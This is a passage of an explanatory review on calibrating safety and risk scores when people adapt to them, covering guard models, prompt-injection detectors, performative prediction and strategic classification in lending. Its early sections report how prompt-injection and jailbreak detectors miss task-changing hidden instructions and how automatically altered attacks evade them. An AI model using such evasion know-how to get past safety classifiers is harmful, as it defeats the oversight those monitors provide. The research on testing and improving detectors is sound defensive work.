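| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

Temperature scaling barely helped here, partly because it can't move a score across 50%. It helped more with scores for responses to the same prompts, cutting Llama-Guard3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8%. On one benchmark of ordinary and adversarial prompts, fitting the temperature to a different dataset cut Llama-Guard's ECE only from 28.6% to 26.0%, while fitting it to 100 examples from the same source as the benchmark cut ECE to 19.9%.

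Contextual calibration improves Llama-Guard2's harm scores when nearly every prompt in a test is harmful, but it can make them worse when many prompts are harmless. The model gives a blank prompt a 98.9% chance of being safe, so the correction adds 4.5 to the log-odds of harm for every prompt, which raises a harm score of 5% to 83%. On two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26.5% to 15.0% and from 30.3% to 14.8%. On a benchmark where 31% of prompts are harmful, ECE rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. The correction could do even more damage in a real chatbot, where most requests are harmless.

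### Attacks that score close to zero

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that a language model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors of such attacks. Biswas set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless items in a clean benchmark, then kept that threshold for other datasets. The table gives the share of attacks missed.

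| Detector | Clean benchmark | Jailbreak prompts | Harmful instructions in documents | Task-changing instructions in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |

These detectors had low miss rates on jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. This is unsurprising because such prompts resemble the detectors' training data. The detectors did worst on hidden instructions that change the model's task but contain nothing harmful themselves.

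The attacks they missed had average scores of 1% or less. As Biswas points out, these scores are low partly because a missed attack must by definition score below the threshold, and the thresholds lay between 0.4% and 2.8%. But the scores were generally well below the threshold, so a scorer that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not send these attacks.

Recalibration could help some detectors but not others. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model as a detector. On the task-changing instructions, it ranked attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but missed 80% of them because the old threshold was too high for the new data. The three dedicated detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63 on the same attacks, so no threshold would have worked well for them.

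Biswas then simulated adaptation by using software to alter 91 attacks so that they scored lower. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. However, the share of attacks that worked on the target model fell from 38% to 15%, because disguising an instruction also made the model less likely to follow it. Strategic classification assumes that changing features has this kind of drawback, and Biswas measured it on real detectors, although the attacker was a program and not a person with something to gain.

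Guard models vary a good deal in how well they handle known attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports accuracies from 38.0% to 85.3% on 1,445 test prompts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* reports that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every attack technique it examined. But a company may not run that filter, and a filter can detect an attack without producing a calibrated score.

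### Why the usual error hides them

Biswas proves that confident misses can have almost no effect on the ordinary ECE, which pools attacks with harmless items. With N items sorted into bands b, the definition can be rewritten as

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i \in b}(s_i - y_i)\Bigr|$$

If m attacks with scores near zero had been harmless instead, each would have a y of 0 rather than 1, which would change one inner sum by 1. An absolute value can't change by more than the number inside it does, so the ECE would change by at most m/N. Ten such attacks among 10,000 requests therefore add at most 0.1 percentage points to the ECE, however much harm they do.

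The starkest example is the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector, tested on 838 documents, 60 of which contained harmful instructions. Its pooled ECE was 6.2%, only one percentage point lower than the 7.2% (60/838) that a detector would get by giving every document a score of zero.

Biswas proposes computing the error on attacks alone, where the true rate of harm is 100%. This attack-conditional calibration error is 1 minus the average score of the attacks. For the same detector and documents, it was 90.7%, so the attacks' average score was 9.3%.

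That figure is hard to interpret as a calibration error. A detector that gave every document a score of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated on this test, yet its error on attacks alone would be 92.8%, worse than Prompt-Guard-2's. More generally, if a score S is calibrated, its error on attacks alone is

$$E[\,1 - S \mid Y = 1\,] = \frac{E[\,S(1-S)\,]}{E[S]}$$

This measure is zero only if every score is 0 or 1, which for a calibrated score means perfect detection. So it penalises a detector for failing to separate attacks from harmless documents, even when its probabilities are right. It is useful for showing how confidently a detector passes attacks, but it partly measures missed detection.

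The detector gave scores below 0.4% to 13 attacks and about 665 harmless documents, so attacks made up 1.9% of this lowest band, nearly five times the highest score in it. The scores were too low on this test, but that conclusion depends on the test's mix of documents. If only 1 document in 1,000 were an attack and the detector missed the same share of them, the rate in the lowest band would be about 0.025%, and the scores there could be right or even too high. Nobody can tell whether a deployed detector's low scores are too low without knowing how common attacks are in its traffic.

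### Guard models trained for better probabilities

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) derives a guard model's probabilities by hiding the text being judged and comparing how well the model can reconstruct it under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The model's expected calibration error (ECE) on seven benchmarks was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, an established guard model.

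Converting this comparison to a probability assumes that harmful and harmless items are equally common. If the comparison is otherwise accurate but only 1% of requests are harmful, a score of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 8.3%. Shifting every logit can correct for this, as with undersampled fraud data, but only if the base rate is known.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to predict from a response's first few tokens (words or parts of words) how likely the full response is to be harmful. The chatbot completes each opening 16 times, and a second model judges each completion. If 4 of the 16 are harmful, the guard model is trained to predict 25%. Most guard models learn only from "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so this method trains ProbGuard much more directly to estimate risk.

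Huang and colleagues tested it on three chatbots and three datasets, ten tokens into each response. Its Brier score averaged 0.029 and its ECE averaged 3.7%. The best of 13 alternatives, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors responses as they appear, averaged 0.142 and 13.1%.

These Brier scores aren't comparable with those reported elsewhere, because they measure the distance from the sampled share of harmful completions instead of from a yes-or-no outcome. When the true risk is 50%, even a perfect forecaster has an ordinary Brier score of 0.25, but could score close to zero on this measure.

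The second model's mistakes are a more serious problem. When checked against a dataset's own labels, it flagged 94.4% of harmful responses but also 5.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, an opening with a true risk of 1% would have an average target of 6.7%. ProbGuard would learn to predict 6.7% and appear perfectly calibrated, because the same model also supplies the targets for the test.

Huang and colleagues also tried six kinds of attack on one chatbot. Without a guard, between 24% and 62% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of attack and the dataset. With the largest version of ProbGuard, at most 1% did. They report only success rates for these attacks, so we can't infer from the low ECE that the scores stay calibrated under attack.

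### Is there any record of drift in service?

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether safety scores hold up as users adapt. It reconstructs how prompts changed over time, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. When a detector was trained on the first month and left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

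The harmless requests came from real conversations, but most of the jailbreaks were simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, and used the votes to estimate which ones people were using each day. They say privacy restrictions prevented them from testing on chatbot companies' own traffic.

The study also assumes that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. Jailbreaks changed partly because companies had trained their chatbots to resist the old ones, so people were adapting to the chatbots rather than to the detector's score, and the detector went out of date as a side effect. The miss rate is the share of jailbreaks the detector fails to catch, so it doesn't show how far the detector's probabilities drifted.

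Retraining the jailbreak detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged. This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues warn that this method fails against completely new attacks. If an attack scores close to zero, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that label.

Companies publish little evidence on whether these scores hold up as users adapt. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports tests only on data available when the model was released in September 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic for an earlier set of safety classifiers. That rate doesn't count harmful requests that get through, so it could stay the same while attackers learned to get past the classifiers.

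The main obstacle is a lack of labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) proposes a substitute, an alarm that compares the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. The alarm detected the change in 86.8% of simulated streams, after about 40 items on average when it compared 100 scores at a time. But the simulated change was drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and attackers learn to lower their scores, the share of scores below any given value changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is far too little for an alarm based on 100 scores to detect.

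Updating the language model behind a safety score can cause a similar failure that is hard to notice. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines classifiers that use a language model's internal representation of a text. Shifting that representation by 1% to 2%, to simulate a model update, cut accuracy to between 50% and 55%, about the same as guessing. Average confidence stayed between 70% and 75%, so a team monitoring only confidence could have missed the failure.

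Leong also tested whether a second classifier could catch attacks that fooled the first. The second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that the first had scored as safe. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, the simulated attacker took both into account, and 11 of 20 attacks ended with both scores below 50%.

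## Can a score be calibrated to a population that reacts to it?

People may respond to a recalibrated score in ways that make it wrong again. If their reactions are mild enough, repeated recalibration settles on a score that matches the outcomes it helps to produce. But that score may not be the most accurate one available, and the most general guarantee that a calibrated score exists doesn't cover cases where people change their features.

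### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard framework. Features and outcomes come from D(θ), the distribution that results once the scorer has deployed a model with parameters θ and people have responded. Most machine learning instead assumes one fixed distribution. The function D, called the distribution map, allows for any kind of response, strategic or not. For example, a bank that charges risky applicants more interest may cause some of the defaults it predicted.

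The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is a loss such as squared error. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

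$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,]$$

A scorer can check that a model is stable by deploying it, collecting the data and seeing whether any other model fits those data better. Checking that the model is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because deploying a different model would have produced different data.

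A stable model is calibrated against the outcomes that follow its deployment. If items scored 0.3 prove harmful 40% of the time, changing their score to 0.4 lowers their average squared error by 0.01, so the original model can't have been the best fit. This argument assumes the scorer can choose the recalibrated model.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is

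$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

μ is the feature's own effect, and ε is the effect of the prediction. If both are 0.2 and X = 1, a model fitted before any prediction influences the coin gives 0.70. Deploying that model raises the true probability to 0.74. Retraining gives a prediction of 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748. Each retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.75, where the prediction and the true probability agree.

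| Model | Predicted | Occurs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Lowest loss | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest loss overestimates the probability by almost seven points. To see why, write p for the prediction and q for the true probability. The average squared error is

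$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$$

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (q − p)² is the calibration error. Raising the prediction from 0.75 to 0.833 makes the outcome more predictable, which cuts q(1 − q) from 0.1875 to 0.1789. The calibration error adds back only 0.0044.

If Y is a harm, this model raises its rate from 75% to 76.7% in the group with X = 1 and lowers it from 25% to 23.3% in the other group. The loss is lower because the groups have moved further apart, and total harm is unchanged if the groups are the same size.

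Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the coin is typical. Suppose that raising the prediction by one point raises the true probability by α points. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$p - q = \alpha\,\bigl(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

For the coin, that is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067. The error disappears only if the prediction has no influence or is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost never calibrated. For yes-or-no outcomes, a specially designed loss can make the error arbitrarily small, but its penalties must then vary enormously across the probability scale.

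Ordinary retraining doesn't have this problem because it treats the latest data as fixed, so it doesn't favor a model for having made the outcomes easier to predict.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends largely on sensitivity, which is how much the data change when the model changes. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

$$W\bigl(D(\theta), D(\theta')\bigr) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

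W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier linear example, where c measures how hard it is for agents to change their features, they shift them by θ/(2c). The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2c), which is higher when gaming is easier.

The convergence theorem also needs two conditions on the loss. It must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data (smoothness). Suppose that two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most εLd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the retrained models can then be at most εLd/γ apart. If

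$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

retraining brings any two models closer together, so it converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the coin, the ratio is 0.2, and three retrainings remove more than 99% of the initial error. With a ratio of 0.9, the same improvement could take 44.

The two-band example (1,000 items scored 20% and 250 scored 80%, with 200 harmful in each band) illustrates this for people who game a score. Suppose that only the people behind the upper band's harmful items can change their features, and that each does so if the gap between the two scores exceeds a personal threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, so a gap of 0.6 leads half of these people to change their features.

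| Scores in use | Harmful items that move | Actual rates of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0% and 80.0% | 100 | 27.3% and 66.7% |
| 27.3% and 66.7% | 66 | 24.9% and 72.9% |
| 24.9% and 72.9% | 80 | 25.9% and 70.6% |
| 25.7% and 71.3% | 76 | 25.7% and 71.3% |

The table shows the first three rounds and the final result. The first recalibration overshoots because narrowing the gap between the scores also gives people less reason to game them. Later rounds settle on scores that are calibrated even though 76 people are still gaming them.

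If the costs are halved, so that they run from 0 to 0.6, all 200 people move when the scores are 20% and 80%, which leaves no harmful items in the upper band. The scorer then recalibrates the upper band to 0%, nobody has a reason to move into the lower band, and the original rates return. Recalibration alternates between these two situations forever. There is a calibrated pair of scores, at about 28% and 63%, with 115 people gaming. The scorer could reach it by moving each score only halfway towards the observed rate every round.

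Sometimes no stable score exists. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank reviews every account that scores 50% or more. The review always prevents fraud, and every account the bank doesn't review turns out to be fraudulent. A score of 100% leads to no fraud, so retraining changes the score to 0%, which leads to fraud every time. No score matches the fraud rate it produces. Sensitivity is infinite because a tiny change in the score around 50% reverses the outcome.

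A loss with no curvature can also make retraining jump between extremes, even when people react only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large parameters to the usual logistic loss when they simulated borrowers who game a credit score. They used 18,357 real credit records and let borrowers alter three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly to the model and diverged when they reacted strongly. The researchers tracked loss and accuracy but not calibration.

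The penalty can damage calibration. If the scorer adds 0.25θ² to the squared error in the coin example, retraining converges to a prediction of 0.690, but the event occurs with probability 0.738. That model is stable for the penalised loss but not calibrated. Oesterheld and colleagues object to such penalties because they reward inaccurate probabilities even when predictions don't influence the outcome.

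Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the ratio εL/γ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and reactions that are linear in the model. But it is a worst-case result for models with many parameters. If the reaction is continuous, a scorer adjusting a single number can find a stable value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

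A scorer rarely knows the sensitivity. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models. The Kenyan phone experiment came fairly close, because it assigned scoring rules at random. People may also take years to adjust to a new lending model. If a bank retrains before they finish, it fits its model to a temporary mixture of old and new behaviour.

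### The dispute over public forecasts

Economists argued over a version of this problem long before machine learning. In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Herbert Simon disagreed in 1954, and so did Grunberg and Modigliani that same year in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers used a fixed-point theorem to show that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

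A forecast of a single probability can be right even if higher forecasts make the event less likely, as long as the chance of the event varies continuously with the forecast. Let g(p) be the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. Since g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, a continuous g must equal p for some p from 0 to 1. If ε in the coin example is −0.2, retraining gives forecasts of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.668 and settles at 0.667.

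The argument doesn't show how to find a correct forecast, and there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Retraining from a forecast of 50% leads down to 10%, while retraining from 70% leads up to 90%. Both end points are calibrated and have an average squared error of 0.09, but the bank is much better off at 10%.

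Continuity is also a strong assumption, as the example of the bank that reviews accounts at a 50% cut-off showed. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Calibration by randomising

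Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a scorer can always efficiently find an approximately calibrated predictor, however abruptly outcomes respond to predictions. The proof allows the predictor to randomise and assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not features.

Randomising the scores solves the problem of the bank that reviews accounts. Suppose the bank randomly gives half its accounts a score of 50% and the rest 49.9%. It reviews the first half, which prevents fraud there, while every account in the other half is fraudulent. The overall fraud rate is 50% and the average score is 49.95%. The scores are therefore calibrated when grouped to the nearest whole percentage, but comparing the two halves shows that both scores are badly wrong.

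Perdomo therefore defines calibration by a chosen set of tests. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of features x and prediction p, and the predictor passes if

$$\bigl|\,E[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\bigr| \le \tau$$

for every test in the set, where τ is a small tolerance and people's outcomes y come from the world in which the scorer uses the predictor. A test that gives everyone equal weight compares the average prediction with the average outcome. Other tests can concentrate on predictions near 30%, or on small businesses with predictions near 30%. A predictor that passes them all is performatively multicalibrated.

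The scorer can build one in three steps:

1. Choose an online calibration algorithm, which updates its prediction rule after every outcome and keeps its accumulated error on the tests small even against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome.
2. Run the algorithm on n people, recording each person's outcome and saving every rule it uses.
3. For each new person, pick one of the n saved rules at random and use its prediction.

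The algorithm can withstand an opponent who chooses outcomes to make it fail, so it can also cope with people whose outcomes merely respond to its predictions. This is why the proof doesn't need a smooth reaction. The final predictor is an average of the saved rules, so its error is close to the average error during the n rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

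$$\frac{R(n)}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln|C| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where R(n) is the algorithm's bound on accumulated error and |C| is the number of tests.

For one of the algorithms that Perdomo uses, this bound is about 1.2 percentage points with ten tests, a million people and 95% confidence. That is too coarse for card fraud, where the base rate may be 0.1%. If a test covers only 1% of people, the bound guarantees nothing about that group, because 1.2 points overall corresponds to about 120 points within the group, and no error can exceed 100. The real error may be much smaller, but a fraud team would have to measure it.

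### Calibrated but uninformative

A predictor can satisfy this definition while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In Perdomo's example, which has no features, the probability of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a predictor that randomises between 50% and a value very slightly above it passes any fixed set of tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, because the two errors cancel.

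That predictor has an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for a fair coin, and practically the worst of any available forecast. Always forecasting 0% would be miscalibrated by one percentage point, since the event would then happen 1% of the time, but outcomes would be almost perfectly predictable, with an average squared error of only 0.01.

If the event is a harm, a forecast of 0% nearly eliminates it, while a forecast of 100% makes it almost certain. Both forecasts have a loss of 0.01, so a scorer meant to reduce harm needs an objective that explicitly includes harm reduction. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call this the tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. Schools, for example, predict which pupils will fail to graduate so they can help those pupils.

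Good calibration can conceal harm that a score causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict death. A high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the score.

One remedy is to predict the outcome separately for each possible decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this for loans, where a lender could estimate the risk of default at each interest rate. Similarly, a card issuer could define its score as the probability that a payment is fraudulent if there is no further check. Adding a check would then change the outcome without making the score wrong. Kim and Perdomo show how to learn such predictions from data in which the scorer assigned decisions at random, and how to use them for different goals without retraining.

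### Why changing features breaks the guarantee

None of this solves gaming, in which people change their features without changing their outcomes. Kim and Perdomo state that their framework, in which only outcomes respond, doesn't capture strategic classification.

Perdomo's proof fails at the third step because a predictor that chooses among saved rules at random behaves like an average of those rules only if each person's features stay the same. People who game the score must choose their features before they know which rule will apply to them, so they respond to the whole mixture of rules.

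Suppose the linear example has a movement cost of 1 and two saved rules that rely on different features. During training, agents know which rule is in force and lower its logit by 1, so the scorer learns to add 1 back. After deployment, agents don't know which rule they will face, so they move half as far on each feature. The logit falls by only 0.5, but the scorer still adds 1, so an item with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 62%.

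The online algorithm itself can handle changes in both features and outcomes, so a scorer could keep it running instead of saving its rules. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach that recalibrates repeatedly while keeping a chosen measure of error within a limit.

A score that gives everyone the base rate is uninformative, but it also stays calibrated however much people game it, as long as gaming doesn't change the true risk.

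## Is a calibrated score the best one against agents who game it?

A calibrated score is often not the best basis for decisions when people game it. People game their data more when decisions depend more strongly on it. A scorer who gives the data less weight than calibration requires therefore gets more informative data and can make smaller errors overall. The most accurate estimates under gaming are too close to the average, whereas the most accurate forecast in the coin example was too extreme.

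### Why it can pay to underreact

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a scorer who wants to know a quantity η, such as an applicant's creditworthiness, but sees only x, which the applicant can inflate. The scorer's estimate also sets the size of the loan:

$$y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

β measures how strongly the decision follows the data. Applicants want a high y, and inflating x costs them (x − η)²/(2mγ), where γ is the applicant's gaming ability and m is how easy x is to manipulate in general. As in the earlier linear example, they inflate x until a further step would cost as much as it gains, which gives

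$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

The scorer can subtract the average inflation by adjusting β₀, but can't tell a sound applicant from a weaker one who is good at gaming.

Suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. If β₀ makes the estimates right on average, their mean squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from giving x too little weight, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. A naive scorer collects data before anyone has a reason to game, finds that x equals η, and chooses β = 1. After people respond, the error is 1.00, the same as ignoring x and giving everyone the average.

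The scorer could keep refitting the rule. When people respond to β, a regression of η on x has a slope of 1/(1 + β²), so successive refits give 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and eventually settle at 0.682, which is the performatively stable rule. A regression of η on this rule's estimates has a slope of 1, so the estimates are calibrated in that sense, but they have an error of 0.318.

Choosing β to minimise the error formula gives β = 0.590 and an error of 0.289, which is 9% lower. The table splits each error into the part that no linear rule could remove, given the gamed data, and the part that a better linear rule could remove.

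| Rule | β | Information lost to gaming | Poor use of the data | Total error | β after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore x | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Committed | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.742 |
| Stable | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.5 |

The stable rule makes the best use of its data, so lowering β slightly from its stable value does almost no harm. But it also reduces gaming, and that benefit is proportional to the change, so some reduction must help. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule is always flatter than any stable rule with a positive β.

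The committed rule looks wrong to anyone who checks it, because people whose estimate is 1 above the average are really about 1.26 above it (0.742/0.590). An analyst could correctly show that raising β to 0.742 would cut the error on the existing data from 0.289 to 0.258. But once people responded to the new rule, the error would rise to 0.370, and further refits would lower it only to 0.318. The scorer therefore has to leave a known miscalibration in place to keep the error at 0.289.

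### Calibrated estimates with flatter decisions

The scorer can avoid this conflict by using one number to make decisions and reporting another. A lender could set loan sizes with β = 0.590 and report a calibrated estimate, with a slope of 0.742, for forecasting losses. The reported estimate would have an error of 0.258, lower than the 0.318 from a single calibrated number that also sets the loans. A fraud team could report calibrated probabilities while letting its review priorities rise less steeply with risk.

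This works only if people gain nothing from the reported number. If a second lender started using it to set loans, applicants would have a reason to inflate x further, and the estimate would become less accurate.

Credit bureaus sell scores to lenders, who make their own lending decisions. Consumers can game these scores, for example by spreading spending over several cards, which lowers the share of their credit limit in use without making them any less likely to default. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that a score can discourage such gaming and still be right on average. The score gives less weight to some features, especially those that people differ widely in their ability to fake, and more weight to others. Since the lender sees only the total score, it can do no better than take it at face value.

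In one of Ball's examples, two features measure an applicant's quality equally well, but people vary twice as much in their ability to fake the second. Solving the equations for that example gives these weights and errors, with quality scaled to have a variance of 1:

| Arrangement | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
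| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Lender commits to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

A lender who could see both features under the second arrangement would want weights of 0.335 and 0.289, which would bring the gaming back. The gains here are tiny, because the error would be 0.333 even without gaming. A linear score based on a single feature reveals that feature completely, so hiding the feature behind the score has no effect.

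### When commitment fails or isn't needed

A scorer needs market power to keep a flatter rule. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to competitors that use it fully. They therefore treat the stable rule as a prediction of what a competitive market will produce, and the flatter one as something a regulator might impose. A search engine or a dominant marketplace has more freedom to keep a flatter rule, but routine retraining would still undo it unless someone had told the engineers not to change the rule.

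The gain also depends on people differing in their ability to game. If everyone inflates x by the same amount, the scorer can subtract it and recover η exactly, as in the earlier example where every logit fell by 1. Gaming can also be harmless when better candidates find it easier to produce a good signal, as in the standard economic model of signalling. The signals then still separate them from worse candidates, and the stable rule is already perfect.

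When gaming ability is unrelated to η, the best β is at least about 79% of the stable one, however easy gaming becomes. Correlation between gaming ability and η can change this result considerably. For example, sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. Their gaming narrows the range of x, and the best β may then exceed even the naive value of 1, though it stays below any stable value. In an extreme case of this kind, the committed rule is almost perfect, while the stable one is barely better than ignoring x.

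The result reverses if the scorer values gaming ability enough. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because that skill will help them later. With m = 1 and no correlation, the college should react more strongly to test scores than the stable rule does once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it is trying to predict.

The Kenyan phone experiment is the closest field test of commitment, because its manipulation-aware rule deliberately gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake. But the experiment compared that rule with a naive one, not with a rule refitted until it was stable, so it doesn't show how much commitment adds to ordinary refitting.

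### Stricter thresholds and honest people

A scorer who accepts or rejects people can respond to gaming by setting a stricter threshold, which for a harm score means blocking at a lower score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can improve accuracy but makes it harder for people who deserve acceptance to get it.

In this example, a lender's applicants have chances of repaying spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Without gaming, accepting everyone at 50% or above gives the highest accuracy, 75%. With gaming, applicants can raise their apparent chance without changing the real one. Each percentage point costs them 4% of the loan's value to them, so they will pay for up to 25 points. The burden in the table is the average cost of being accepted for people who would repay, as a share of the loan's value to them, including those who would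 give up because the cost is too high.

| Threshold | Lowest real chance accepted | Accuracy | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 68.8% | 0.17 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 73.4% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 50% | 75.0% | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 75%, the lender accepts exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody gamed the score. But an applicant whose real chance of repaying is 60% must now spend 60% of the loan's value on raising their score, when before they would have spent nothing. The score is also miscalibrated at the threshold, because applicants who have just reached 75% repay only 62.5% of the time.

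Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over the original threshold increases the burden. They also find a range of thresholds that a lender would have no reason to change after looking at the resulting data. In this example the range runs from 62.5% to 75%. Choosing 62.5% instead of 75% lowers accuracy by 1.6 points and the burden by 42%.

The burden can fall unequally. If a second group has the same chances of repaying but pays 50% more for each point, its extra burden rises from 0.08 at the lowest threshold to 0.28 at the highest. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores, scaled from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold widened the gap in burden between them even when both groups paid the same for each point. The scores and repayments were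 real, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

A stricter threshold backfires if people game the score less than the scorer expects. If nobody in the lender example could change their apparent chance, a threshold of 75% would reject everyone between 50% and 75%, and accuracy would fall to 68.8%. Because people usually take time to learn how a rule works, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually.

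### Hiding some or all of the rule

Keeping the scoring rule secret worked fairly well as a defence over a week in Kenya, but secrecy also makes it harder for the scorer to predict how people will behave. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, credit Ghalme and colleagues (2021) with first showing that a scorer can make fewer errors by publishing its classifier than by hiding it.

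Frequent changes to a hidden rule can increase the scorer's mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might prepare for last year's admission criteria. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the scorer's mistakes by a factor that depends on how long people remember. If each rule gets 90% of the weight of the next one, the factor is 10. In other cases, the factor is the number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one.

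These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of people, so typical losses could be much smaller. They also assume that the scorer doesn't randomise and that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly after gaming. A scorer that started with that rule could use it every time and make no mistakes, whether or not the rule was hidden. The losses come from having to learn the rule while people respond to out-of-date versions of it.

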